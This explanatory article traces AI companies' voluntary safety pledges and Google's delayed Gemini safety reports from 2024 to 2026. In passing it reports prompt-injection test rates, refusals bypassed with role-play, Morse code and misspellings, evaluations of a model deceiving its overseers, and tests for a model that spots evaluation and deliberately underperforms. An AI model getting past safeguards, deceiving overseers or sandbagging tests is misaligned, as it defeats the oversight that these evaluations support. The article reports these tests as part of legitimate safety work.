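# How distrust of AI companies' safety self-governance spread from OpenAI to Google, xAI and Meta, 2024–2025

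## Company safety promises and the loss of trust in OpenAI

In the AI industry, self-governance means that a company sets its own safety rules, applies them and reports on how well it followed them, while no outside body can enforce them. It matters most for frontier models, the general-purpose AI models that match or exceed the most capable models of their time. Only a few companies build these, including OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT; Google, whose AI laboratory is Google DeepMind; Meta, the owner of Facebook; and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company.

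In 2023 and 2024, OpenAI, Google, xAI and Meta promised governments that they would test their strongest models for danger and tell the public what they found. OpenAI was the first to lose critics' trust, in May 2024, when the leaders of its long-term safety team resigned and reporters revealed how the company had kept departing staff quiet. In 2025 critics made similar complaints against the other three, beginning with Google's release of Gemini 2.5 Pro without a safety report. Nearly all of these disputes are about what exactly the company had promised. The promises are short and loosely worded, so their wording needs attention first.

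### What self-governance consisted of

Before releasing a model, a company tests it. Much of this work is red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make the model misbehave. Some of it is dangerous-capability evaluations, which measure whether the model could help someone cause severe harm, for example with a biological weapon or a cyberattack. The company then publishes a safety report, which OpenAI calls a system card and Google and Meta call a model card. Companies also write safety frameworks, standing policies that set out which risks they test for, what level of risk they will not accept and what they will do if a model reaches it. They also promise governments that they will do these things.

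Deep Research is an OpenAI tool that searches the web, reads what it finds and writes a long report for the user. OpenAI's safety report on the tool, the *Deep Research System Card* (2025), describes each risk, what the company did about it and how well that worked. One risk is prompt injection, where someone hides malicious instructions on a web page for the model to follow. OpenAI tested these attacks before and after adding safety measures. In the worst case, a test involving images, the attack succeeded in 5 of 27 attempts (18.52%) before and 1 of 38 (2.63%) after. With so few attempts, the percentages are less precise than they look. The system card also includes unflattering results. Outside testers got past some of the model's refusals with role-play, Morse code and deliberate misspellings. On a bias test, the model answered only 63% of the ambiguous questions correctly, because it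 tended not to answer that it did not know.

The card also covers catastrophic risks, which OpenAI assessed under its Preparedness Framework. At that time the framework had four risk categories: cybersecurity, persuasion, the model's ability to act autonomously, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the test results and rated each category Low, Medium, High or Critical. OpenAI could release a model only if it scored Medium or below with safeguards in place, and could keep developing it only if it scored High or below.

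So the company wrote the rating scale, ran the tests and scored the results. A published report lets outsiders see which dangers the company tested for, how it tested and where the model did badly, although the company still controls the process. Without a report, outsiders have only the company's word that it ran the tests.

### The White House and G7 promises

The first major set of promises dates from July 2023, when the Biden administration secured voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. There are eight commitments in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), and two of them matter here. In the first, companies commit to internal and external red-teaming for all major public releases of new models within scope, with attention to biological, chemical, radiological and cyber risks and to models that could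 copy themselves. In the sixth, they promise a public report on every "significant" new model that they release to the public and that falls "within scope". Each report should cover:

- the safety evaluations the company carried out, including those for dangerous capabilities so far as it can responsibly disclose them;
- limits in performance that affect what people should use the model for;
- the model's effects on societal risks such as bias;
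- the results of adversarial testing of whether the model was fit to deploy.

Whether a company owes the public a report depends on whether its model is "within scope". The July text covers only models that are "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and gives GPT-4, Claude 2 and PaLM 2 among its examples of existing models. "Current" could mean July 2023 or the day a model is released. On the first reading, almost any flagship model released since July 2023 is within scope, because almost all of them outperform GPT-4. On the second, only a model that beats every rival counts, so a company with the second-best model owes no report. The examples slightly favour the first reading, but the wording remains ambiguous.

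The sixth commitment also contains no deadline. The closest thing to one is in the introduction, which gives companies a duty to make sure products are safe "before introducing them to the public". That duty means testing the products and publishing the results. Critics can reasonably infer that the report should be published when the model is released, but companies can also fairly reply that they never agreed to a date.

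The White House (2023) announced a second round of eight companies that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. xAI never joined. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that the second round also changed the scope. The commitments now covered any model more powerful overall than the company's own best previous model. This test is much easier to apply, and a company trailing its rivals would still have to report on each new flagship. It is unclear whether the new wording also binds the original seven companies, which had agreed to the old wording.

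Companies intended the promises to last until regulation covered substantially the same issues. The government later rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI, but nobody revoked the commitments. The White House had not set up any way to monitor them, which Wang and colleagues consider a basic design flaw.

The second text is the *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, which the leaders of the G7 group of wealthy democracies agreed on 30 October 2023. It is voluntary guidance in eleven points, worded throughout as what developers "should" do. The first point is that they should test their systems at several stages, particularly before deployment. The third is that they should publish transparency reports with "meaningful information for all new significant releases of advanced AI systems". This scope is broader than the White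 House one, because a system can be advanced, and its release significant, without outperforming the rest of the industry.

Governments adopted the code, and companies could then endorse it. Press reports sometimes describe companies as having signed it in October 2023, as *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025) does with Google. Kevin Bankston, an adviser on AI governance at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, told Fortune (2025) that in 2024 Google pledged to follow it. According to CAIDP's *Hiroshima AI Process*, the organisations whose first reports under the code came out on 22 April 2025 included Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but not Meta or xAI.

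### The Seoul promises

The third text, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, comes from the AI Seoul Summit, which the British and South Korean governments hosted together on 21 and 22 May 2024. The UK government's opening-day press release, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, confirms these dates, though some later coverage, including articles by TIME and Nolan, puts the summit in February 2024. Sixteen companies signed at the start, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon and the Chinese company Zhipu.ai. More organisations had joined by 7 February 2025, according to the UK government's page *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

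The full wording is in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a copy in an archive of AI policy documents. It opens with a general promise to follow current best practices, including to "publicly report model or system capabilities, limitations, and domains of appropriate and inappropriate use". That wording is almost identical to the heading of the sixth White House commitment, but the Seoul text omits the duty to report on every significant release and the list of what a report should contain.

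Eight numbered paragraphs follow. Paragraphs II to IV concern safety frameworks. Signatories were to set thresholds for intolerable risk, explain how they would stay below them and, in the extreme, not develop or deploy a model at all if they could not. They had until the next summit, in France in early 2025, to publish a framework. The later disputes mostly concern three other paragraphs:

- **Paragraph I** commits companies to assess the risks of a frontier model across its life, including before they deploy it. They should consider results from outside evaluations "as appropriate", for instance by independent testers or their home governments.
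- **Paragraph VII** commits them to public transparency about how they carry out paragraphs I to VI. They may hold back information if publishing it would increase risk, or would reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the benefit for society. They should still share the more detailed material with trusted actors, including their home governments or an appointed body, again "as appropriate".
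- **Paragraph VIII** commits them to explain how, "if at all", outsiders such as governments, academics and the public take part in assessing the risks of their models, the adequacy of their frameworks and whether they stick to them.

The text is weaker than many summaries of it. Paragraph I requires a risk assessment before deployment, but paragraph VII sets no deadline for telling the public about it. Paragraph VIII does not require a company to let outsiders test anything. A company that used no outside testers could comply by saying so, though it could not easily stay silent on the question.

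Two definitions further narrow the commitments. They apply only to frontier AI, defined as highly capable general-purpose systems that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". The July 2023 White House text was narrower, since it required a model to be more powerful, not just equal. A company's "home government" is that of the country where it has its headquarters. For OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI that is the United States, so the text gives Britain no automatic claim to test their models, even though it co-hosted the summit. Google's case is slightly less clear because DeepMind has its headquarters in London. The commitments list the signatory as "Google", while the British press release lists "Google / Google DeepMind".

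The four companies did not start from the same place:

| Company | White House commitments, July 2023 | First reports under the G7 code, April 2025 | Seoul commitments, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | Yes | No | Yes |
| xAI | No | No | Yes |

xAI signed only the Seoul text. A critic who wants to accuse it of breaking a promise therefore has to work without the clearest sentence in any of the three documents, the White House one about reports on all significant releases.

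Even supporters did not expect the Seoul promises to be enough on their own. In the UK government's press release, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio welcomed them but said other regulatory measures would have to accompany them, and Dan Hendrycks, xAI's safety adviser, described them as a foundation for domestic regulation. Jamie Moles, a manager at the security company ExtraHop, called the agreement "a classic case of empty promises" in Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit*.

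### How OpenAI lost trust in 2024

When it signed in Seoul, OpenAI was in the middle of the worst week its safety reputation had yet had.

The loss of trust centred on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on how people might control AI systems far more capable than themselves. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, led the team with the researcher Jan Leike. OpenAI had publicly pledged 20 percent of its computing resources to the team when it was created, as Lawfare recounted. In November 2023 the board of OpenAI's nonprofit fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, and Sutskever voted in favour. Altman was soon back in charge, and Sutskever was rarely seen afterwards.

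In mid-May 2024 Sutskever announced that he was leaving. Leike resigned a couple of days later and explained publicly that he had long disagreed with the leadership about the company's priorities, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Goldman and Kahn (2024) reported this on 17 May in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*. They also reported that OpenAI had dissolved the team and would fold its work into other research.

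Sutskever made no such complaint, and wrote on leaving that he was confident OpenAI would build AI that was safe and beneficial. Leike also wrote that his team had at times struggled for computing power, and five sources familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) the same. They added that the shortage got worse after the fight between Altman and the board. Lawfare attributed the shortage to a general loss of interest in safety, but the fallout from that fight may also have contributed. Whatever the cause, outsiders could see that OpenAI had made a specific public pledge about safety, and that the people it was meant to benefit said they could not get the resources to do their work. More people left over the summer, and by late August Fortune (2024) could name eight others, including the co-founder John Schulman.

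Trust in OpenAI fell further when Kelsey Piper, a reporter at Vox, revealed that the company's exit agreement barred former employees from criticising it for life, and even from admitting that the agreement existed. Those who refused to sign risked losing their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned, which could be worth millions of dollars. *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* reproduces Altman's reply that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that the exit documents should never have contained such a provision, and that he had not known about it. Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* recounts that Vox then obtained company documents containing such provisions, signed by Altman and other senior executives. The signatures do not prove that Altman had read the provisions, but they made his denial much harder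 to accept.

OpenAI quickly reversed course on 23 May, telling former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity and releasing most of them from the non-disparagement terms, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). The policy change could not fully repair the damage, because OpenAI had used equity that employees had already earned to keep them from criticising it. Under self-governance, the public depends on the company for information, and employees are the main independent check on whether that information is true.

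### The "Right to Warn" letter

Within two weeks, on 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies turned this into a general argument in an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that AI companies know a great deal about the risks of their systems that outsiders don't, have only weak duties to share it with governments and none to share it with the public, and have strong financial reasons to avoid oversight. Employees could warn the public, they said, but confidentiality agreements restricted what they could disclose. Ordinary whistleblower laws were little help because they protect people who report illegal acts, and many of the risks were not yet regulated.

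The signatories addressed four requests to all advanced AI companies:

1. Do not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism of the company over risks, and do not punish such criticism by withholding vested benefits.
2. Set up an anonymous way for staff to raise concerns with the board, with regulators and with an independent expert organisation.
3. Support a culture of open criticism, in which staff can raise such concerns in public so long as they protect trade secrets.
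4. Do not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

Eleven of the thirteen signatories came from OpenAI. The other two were Ramana Kumar, who had left Google DeepMind, and Neel Nanda, who still worked there. Six people signed anonymously, all from OpenAI, including all four of its current employees on the list. Nanda was therefore the only current employee of either company to sign by name.

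The letter is therefore early evidence that the complaint had spread beyond OpenAI, but it offers little evidence of misconduct at other companies. It makes no specific charge against Google. William Saunders, a signatory and former OpenAI employee, explained the letter's four requests in *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*. His only real example of bad practice was OpenAI's exit agreements, and he used a made-up firm called "AICorp" for the rest. The signatories did claim that the incentives are the same at all of these companies, so nobody should rely on any of them to share what they know voluntarily. Two people from Google DeepMind signed the letter by name, nine months before there was a missing Gemini report to complain about.

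### Late and missing reports in 2025

Up to this point, criticism of OpenAI had been about resources and secrecy. Its record on publishing safety reports was comparatively good, and Wang and colleagues gave it the highest score of any company for keeping its White House promises, based on public evidence up to the end of 2024. Its safety reporting also began to worsen in 2025.

OpenAI launched Deep Research at the beginning of February 2025 without a system card, though it had released one for a smaller model, o3-mini, two days earlier. Deep Research was by some measures a big step up. It scored 26.6% on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of very hard academic questions on which the best model had scored 8.3% ten days before. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz asked OpenAI for an explanation and published its answer in *We're in Deep Research*. The company said that it had completed its safety tests and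 governance reviews, that it had rated the underlying model Medium risk, and that it would publish a system card when it extended access from Pro subscribers to the cheaper Plus tier. OpenAI thus tested before any release but considered itself obliged to report only once a release was wide enough.

Mowshowitz thought OpenAI had drawn the line in the wrong place, since anyone willing to pay $200 a month could use the tool, and called the launch strongly against the spirit of the White House and Seoul promises. The policy researcher Miles Brundage accepted the case for releasing AI in stages, but objected that this did not mean "anything goes as long as it's 200/month". The launch probably broke the spirit of the promises but not their wording, since none of the texts sets a deadline and the card did come out on 25 February, 22 days after the launch by TIME's count. Until then, paying customers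 were using a model whose risks nobody outside OpenAI could look up, and OpenAI alone had decided that this access did not yet require a card.

In April 2025, OpenAI said it would not publish a safety report for GPT-4.1 because it was "not a frontier model", given that its reasoning models o3 and o4-mini did better on many benchmarks. OpenAI did publish a report for those two models. Its argument has some support in the Seoul commitments, which cover only models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, and in the White House commitments, which cover only models beyond the frontier, if the frontier moves with time. The argument is weaker under the G7 code, which covers significant releases of advanced systems, because a new OpenAI model is surely such a release.

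*Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) also sets out a safety objection. OpenAI was advertising GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o, an older model whose safety tests had found certain risks, though below the level at which OpenAI would have held it back. A report would have shown whether GPT-4.1 had crossed that level. The frontier exemption assumes that a model is safe enough to go without a report if a better one exists, which follows only if someone has published adequate tests of the better model and the two share the same weaknesses.

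OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in the same week. It dropped persuasion from the risks it would assess before release, two months after the Deep Research card had listed it as one of the four categories. It also reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards" (quoted in Fortune, 2025). Kahn and Nolan found that some experts praised OpenAI for being open about its process, while others were alarmed. The Seoul commitments allow a company to revise its approach if it explains the change publicly. But the new clause made OpenAI's safety limits depend partly on its competitors' behavior. By then, critics were already asking what Google had done with Gemini.

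## Google's release of Gemini 2.5 Pro without a safety report

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a safety report. It labelled the model "Experimental" but claimed that it "leads common benchmarks by meaningful margins", as quoted in Nolan and Kahn (2025), *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*. Google extended access to free users of its Gemini app within days. *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, a timeline by the campaign group PauseAI, dates free public access to the first day, probably because Google also offered the model through AI Studio, its site for developers. By the end of March, anyone could use the model, but people outside Google could not look up its results on any safety test.

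The loose wording of the White House promise does little to excuse Google, because there is a strong case that Gemini 2.5 Pro was within scope on either reading. Google advertised the model as the best available, so it can hardly argue that the model fell short of the frontier. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), published three weeks after the release, lists a score of 84.0% on a set of very hard science questions when each model got one attempt, compared with 80.2% for xAI's Grok 3 and 79.7% for OpenAI's o3-mini. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet did better on one important coding test, scoring 70.3% to Gemini's 63.8%.

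Google's explanations and documents came out in pieces over the next three months:

| Date in 2025 | Days after release | What Google did |
|---|---|---|
| 25 March | 0 | Released the model without a safety report |
| 2 April | 8 | Told Fortune that it had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming" |
| 3 April | 9 | Explained that the release was "experimental" |
| 16 April | 22 | Published a first model card, without dangerous-capability results |
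| 28 April | 34 | Published a fuller card |
| 9 May | 45 | Revised the card to cover an updated model, released on 6 May |
| June | 68 to 97 | Published a longer technical report on the model family |

Critics complained that Google's safety report for Gemini 2.5 Pro was late, that it lacked detail when it came, and that in the meantime outsiders could not tell whether Google had tested the model at all.

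### The "experimental" explanation

Google responded to the charge of lateness by calling the release experimental. According to PauseAI, Google's head of product for Gemini told the news site TechCrunch on 3 April that this was why the model had no model card.

Labeling a model experimental doesn't change its abilities or who has access to it, which determine what someone can do with it if it is dangerous. There is still some sense in waiting to publish a safety report, since a company may want to try a model on real users before settling on the version it will sell, and a careful report on a version that disappears three weeks later is not worth much. OpenAI had reasoned similarly about Deep Research in February, but it had at least limited access to people paying $200 a month, while Google gave its experimental model away.

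Google's own documents further weaken the explanation, because they show that the release with a model card differed mainly in name from the earlier release without one. The card, dated 16 April, is for Gemini 2.5 Pro *Preview*, the version that Google thought was ready for a report. But Google ran all the card's Gemini benchmark tests on "gemini-2.5-pro-exp-03-25", the experimental release of 25 March. In a footnote to the 9 May revision, Google confirmed that the model it had been calling Preview was the one it now called Experimental (03-25).

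A developer can also keep the "experimental" label on a model for as long as it likes. Google released an earlier model, Gemini 2.0 Pro, only as experimental, and Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, the company's public list of safety documents, has no card for it. If experimental models need no report, a developer can avoid publishing one indefinitely by keeping the label.

The label could not explain why Gemini 2.0 Flash, a smaller model that Google had made generally available in February 2025, had no model card at the start of April either. Google DeepMind's list has a card for 2.0 Flash dated 15 April and one for the even smaller 2.0 Flash-Lite dated 10 April. The list shows when Google published or last updated each card, so the first versions may have come out earlier. But three cards dated within a week, for models released over several months, suggest that Google was clearing a backlog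 after the press had noticed it.

Google announced Gemini 2.5 Flash, the smaller sibling of 2.5 Pro, that same month and again had no report ready. A spokesperson promised that one was "coming soon" (Gülen, 2025, *Experts say Gemini 2.5 safety report is too thin*). The 2.5 Flash card on Google's list is dated 26 September 2025. This must be the date of a later update or a combined card, since the card also covers an image model.

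### What the first card contained

Kahn and Nolan counted six pages in the first card, and other reporters counted eight. The file has seven numbered pages and a cover, so eight is right if the cover counts. The section on ethics and safety runs from page 5 to page 7, and much of it describes procedures.

In that section Google listed the kinds of testing it had done. The model team ran automated and human evaluations during and after training. Specialist teams and automated systems tried to make the model break its rules. Staff outside the model team ran what Google calls assurance evaluations, which inform the decision to release. Google DeepMind's internal Responsibility and Safety Council reviewed the results and made that decision. Google also listed evaluations under its Frontier Safety Framework, which covers the most severe risks.

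The actual results fit in a table of five rows. Google compared the model with an older one, Gemini 1.5 Pro, on automated tests:

- violations of its safety policies fell by 3.6 percentage points for text in English, 2.1 points for other languages and 4.2 points for questions about images;
- the tone of the model's refusals improved by 5.7 points;
- its ability to follow instructions while staying safe improved by 12.6 points.

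These figures are hard to interpret because Google did not publish the starting levels. A fall of 3.6 points would eliminate 90% of violations if the older model had broken the rules 4% of the time, but only 9% if it had broken them 40% of the time. Google also noted that the table excluded human evaluation and red-teaming. The main safety limitations Google reported were that the model refused too many harmless requests and could sound "preachy".

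The card had no results for dangerous capabilities, no results from adversarial testing and no discussion of bias, all of which the White House promise lists. Google wrote that separate reports on dangerous capabilities would follow at regular intervals, "including one coming soon".

Bankston, the governance adviser at the Center for Democracy and Technology, called the card "meager" and a sign of "a race to the bottom on AI safety and transparency". Peter Wildeford, co-founder of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, objected that the card was so sparse and so late that no one could check whether Google was keeping its public safety commitments. Thomas Woodside, co-founder of the Secure AI Project, pointed out, according to Gülen, that Google had last published dangerous-capability results in June 2024, for a model it had announced that February. This criticism is the most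 damaging because it concerns Google's habits over ten months rather than one hurried launch.

One criticism in the same article is wrong as stated. Gülen wrote that, according to the experts, the card did not mention the Frontier Safety Framework. The card dated 16 April mentions it once, with a link, but gives no results from tests under the framework. For anyone trying to judge the model's risks, leaving out the results is nearly the same as not mentioning the framework.

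Google called the charge that it had reneged on its commitments "inaccurate". Its spokesperson told Kahn and Nolan that Google would publish a more detailed technical report when the final version of the Gemini 2.5 family was fully available, and that it would publish such a report "once per model family". Google also maintained that it had done safety testing and adversarial red-teaming before release, even where its reports did not describe this work in detail.

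This reply partly answers the complaint about lateness, since none of the promises contains a deadline. The "once per model family" rule is harder to defend, because the White House promise was for a report on each significant release, and a family can include several of those, months apart. Bankston also pointed out that if Google reported once per family, it might publish nothing separate on fine-tuned versions, which are models trained further for a special purpose such as coding or cybersecurity. Fine-tuning can change a model's behavior a great deal, so tests on the base model may not reveal much about the fine-tuned versions.

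### The later results and the warning about hacking

Google published the fuller model card on 28 April. The 9 May revision of the *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) is 17 pages long, and about half of it concerns dangerous capabilities. Google marked its additions about the updated model separately, so the rest probably dates from April.

Google defines a critical capability level as the point at which a model could pose a significant risk of severe harm unless the company adds protections. It sets an alert threshold well below that level as an early warning. Google assumes that models improve fairly steadily, so if today's model has not crossed the alert threshold, models built before the next round of tests should not reach the critical level. On that assumption, Google can go without a full set of tests for each of them.

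Google tested Gemini 2.5 Pro in four areas and concluded that it had reached no critical level in any of them:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.** Experts found its answers more detailed and accurate than those of earlier models, and some were potentially usable. But it could not consistently get a user through the key difficult steps. Google's own staff did not run open-ended tests on chemical weapons and left those to outside testers.
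- **Cyberattacks.** On one set of hacking challenges it solved 75 of 76 easy ones, 10 of 13 medium ones and 1 of 13 hard ones. On a newer and more realistic set it solved 6 of 8, 11 of 28 and 4 of 12.
- **AI research.** On a set of machine-learning research tasks it averaged 0.73, where 1 is the score of a good human-written solution. The text of the same card puts it at roughly 10–30% of expert performance. Google had recalculated the first figure for the May revision, and did not explain how the two fit together.
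- **Deceiving its overseers.** It solved 2 of 5 challenges that tested whether it could act without arousing suspicion, and 2 of 11 on whether it understood its own situation well enough to exploit it.

The cyberattack result was the most important. The model failed most of the "hard" challenges, which are set at the level of an experienced security professional. But it did well enough to cross Google's alert threshold for Cyber Uplift Level 1, the point at which a model could cut the cost of a major cyberattack to a tenth or less. Google thought a new version might reach that level within a few months, and it started a response plan with more frequent tests and faster work on protections.

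This was probably no cause for alarm for an ordinary user in April 2025, because the threshold is meant to give early warning, and it did. But the public is supposed to learn from a safety report when a model reaches its developer's warning threshold, and for at least 34 days the public was not told.

The revision of 9 May also gives some idea of how Google handles updates within a model family. Kilpatrick (2025), in *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview*, announced the updated model on 6 May and said Google had released it a couple of weeks early so that developers could start using it. Google repeated some of the hacking tests, and the updated model solved 5 of 8 easy challenges, 13 of 28 medium ones and 4 of 12 hard ones, about the same as before. For the other three areas, Google relied on its results for the March model. Reusing earlier results is reasonable for a small update but works less well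 for the kind of heavily specialised model Bankston had in mind. Google alone decides which kind a new version is.

After these additions, the complaint that Google's reporting was thin was much weaker. In July, the Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared seven companies and rated Google's reporting on biological and chemical risks as moderately detailed. It rated Anthropic's as highly detailed and found none from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

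### Whether Google had tested the model before release

The third and most serious complaint was that, without a model card, outsiders had "no idea if Google actually did any safety evaluations". The newsletter Transformer made this complaint within days of the launch, calling the release "one of the most irresponsible in recent memory" and noting that Google's announcement did not contain the word "safety".

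Transformer gave the example of biological weapons. OpenAI and Anthropic had both recently warned that their models were close to being able to help people build them. Gemini 2.5 Pro was supposed to be better than those models, which raised the question of whether it increased the risk too. Google took a month to publish an answer, which was fairly reassuring.

Sandra Wachter, a professor at the Oxford Internet Institute, told Nolan and Kahn that nobody would bring a car or a plane to market as fast as possible and look into its safety later, and she contrasted this with the AI industry's attitude. A carmaker has to satisfy a regulator, as well as run its own tests, before it sells a car. Google could object that it had also tested its model first, but its customers had only a spokesperson's statement to rely on.

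Bankston suggested two explanations for the delay: either Google had released the model before finishing its safety testing and still hadn't finished by mid-April, or it had finished but had a new policy of withholding the results until the model was available to every Google user. Both explanations can be partly checked against documents Google published later.

The second explanation is wrong if taken strictly, because Google published its dangerous-capability results while 2.5 Pro was still a preview, well before the full release. A weaker version holds up, since Google did tie its reports to stages of release. It published a model card after it stopped calling the model experimental, and the technical report only when the model family became generally available.

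The first explanation is harder to dismiss. On 2 April, Google's spokesperson listed the tests done before the release as "internal development evaluations and assurance evaluations", which are routine checks on whether a model breaks content rules. The spokesperson did not mention dangerous-capability tests, although the word "including" in the statement means Google may have run them too.

The fuller card adds to the doubt. In it, Google said its tests of the older Gemini 2.0 made it confident that the new model would probably stay below every critical level. This follows the logic of the alert thresholds, under which the next model should be safe to release if the older one did not trigger an alert. But Google would not have needed to rely on the Gemini 2.0 results if it already had results for Gemini 2.5.

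One sentence in the first card may contradict Bankston. Google wrote that it had conducted its evaluations and red-teaming "prior to release", and the list that follows includes tests under the Frontier Safety Framework. The contradiction holds if "release" means 25 March, but the card is for the Preview version, so it could also mean the April release. In the 9 May revision, Google removed "prior to release" from the sentence and moved the framework tests from the list to a separate line, which may be ordinary editing. Neither version gives a date for any of the tests.

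The safety scores also changed. Between the first card and the May revision, the March model's improvement on image questions fell from 4.2 points to 0.8, while its improvement on text rose from 3.6 points to 7.0. The model was the same, but Google said it had switched to better evaluations and that readers should not compare the two sets of scores.

Google most likely ran its routine safety tests before 25 March, released the model on the strength of Gemini 2.0's dangerous-capability results, and finished or wrote up the dangerous-capability tests for Gemini 2.5 afterwards. Bankston was probably wrong that testing was still incomplete on 17 April, because the results came out eleven days later and would have taken some time to write up. If this account is right, Google told the truth about testing before release, but the critics were also right to worry, because Google has never shown that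 it ran the dangerous-capability tests before release, including the one that set off an alarm.

Google revealed very little about outside testers, who could have settled the matter. The first card does not mention any. PauseAI noted that the 28 April version referred to "third party external testers" without naming them, and that the technical reports up to June did not name them or say whether any government had taken part. Google also had not answered Fortune's questions about British and American government testers, and British lawmakers raised this in a letter that summer, as Nolan reported.

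The last document, the technical report, came out in June. *Gemini 2.5 Pushing the Frontier with Advanced Reasoning* covers 2.5 Pro, 2.5 Flash, and the older 2.0 Flash and Flash-Lite, according to an online summary of the paper. The report fulfilled Google's April promise of one detailed report per model family. It came about four months after the general release of Gemini 2.0 Flash.

### From Deep Think to Gemini 4

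Google's reporting became much more punctual after this. Its next major test was Deep Think, a version of Gemini 2.5 that works on several hypotheses in parallel before answering. Google presented Deep Think in May 2025 but did not release it, explaining in its announcement, *Gemini 2.5*, that it was taking extra time for frontier safety evaluations and advice from safety experts. It released Deep Think to subscribers on 1 August and published the *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) the same day.

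This card reported a more serious risk than any Google had reported for 2.5 Pro. Google had asked 15 experts, seven of them from outside the company, to work out what an attacker with few resources would need for a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack. The experts estimated that the model was substantially more helpful than searching the web for some of the steps. Google concluded that Deep Think had crossed the alert threshold for such weapons and that it could not rule out the critical level itself. It still released the model, with measures to block dangerous answers, monitor use and close accounts. The Responsibility and Safety Council had reviewed an internal argument that these protections were enough.

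Outsiders can disagree with that decision, but they could read the reasons for it on the day Google made the model available. In March they had no reasons to read or dispute. The card also shows that Google was willing to delay a release for dangerous-capability tests when it expected a big jump in ability. That makes it more puzzling that the company had not done so, or had not shown that it had, for a model it advertised as the best in the world.

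The outside testing was still the weak point. Google wrote that "a small set of specialist independent groups" had examined the model by their own methods, and compared the arrangement to an external audit. But it did not name the groups, so readers could not judge their competence or their ties to the company. The groups' results on weapons and hacking were interim, and their deception tests were still under way when the model came out.

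Google released Gemini 3 Pro and its model card on 18 November 2025. By Google's own description, the *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) held more basic information than earlier cards. The company covered severe risks in a separate document, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report*. Mowshowitz, who had criticised OpenAI over Deep Research, gave Google credit for publishing its safety results with the model rather than a month later. But he was disappointed by how little Google revealed about external testing, and could not understand why it did not name the institutions involved. The AI Agent Index, an academic database at MIT, similarly records in its entry for the Gemini app that Google mentions third parties but does not name them.

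For the models where both dates are clear, the record looks like this:

| Model | First access | First safety report | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025, public | 16 April 2025 | 22 days |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | 1 August 2025, subscribers | 1 August 2025 | None |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025, public | 18 November 2025 | None |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 21 July 2026, public | 21 July 2026 | None |
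| Gemini 4 Argon | 30 September 2026, selected partners | 13 October 2026 | 13 days |

The launch date for 3.6 Flash comes from Constellation Research's *Google launches new Gemini model trio, teases Gemini 4* (2026). By early November, Google DeepMind listed 16 Gemini model cards dated 2026, including some for small audio and image models. In April 2025, Google had been behind on model cards even for 2.0 Flash.

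Google kept to its rule of one detailed report per model family, though. In July 2026, Google DeepMind's *Frontier safety*, an overview of the company's work on severe risks, directed readers to its safety reports for full evaluation results, and the only model listed there was Gemini 3 Pro. Google had by then released Gemini 3.1 Pro, with a model card (2026) dated 19 February, and described it as its most advanced model for complex tasks. The more capable model therefore had a model card but no full report listed. Bankston had worried about this gap for specialised versions, but it can also arise for a flagship model.

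Gemini 4 brought back the question of what counts as a release. On 30 September, Mills (2026) reported in *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4* that Google was giving the first model, Gemini 4 Argon, to a small group of cybersecurity partners. The model card and Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) came 13 days later, along with a post by two Google staff, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026). This differed from March 2025 because the promises concern public releases, not access for a few chosen security firms. Letting defenders try a model that is good at hacking before attackers can get it is also a respectable safety measure.

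The Argon report is far more ambitious than the April 2025 card. It has a section on independent external safety testing in general and another on such testing for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. It also covers whether the model can tell when someone is testing it and deliberately do badly, which would undermine every other result in the report.

Two weeks later, on 28 October, Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon, which it presented as its strongest model, with state-of-the-art cybersecurity abilities (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon*). *Gemini 4 Carbon tops AI rankings, and cyber defenders get it first* (Constantin, 2026) reported that only cyber defenders could use it at first. Google's list of model cards had no entry for Carbon when the company added another model on 5 November. The missing entry proves little, because Google may have published its results elsewhere,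 and it had also given partners access to Argon before publishing that model's report.

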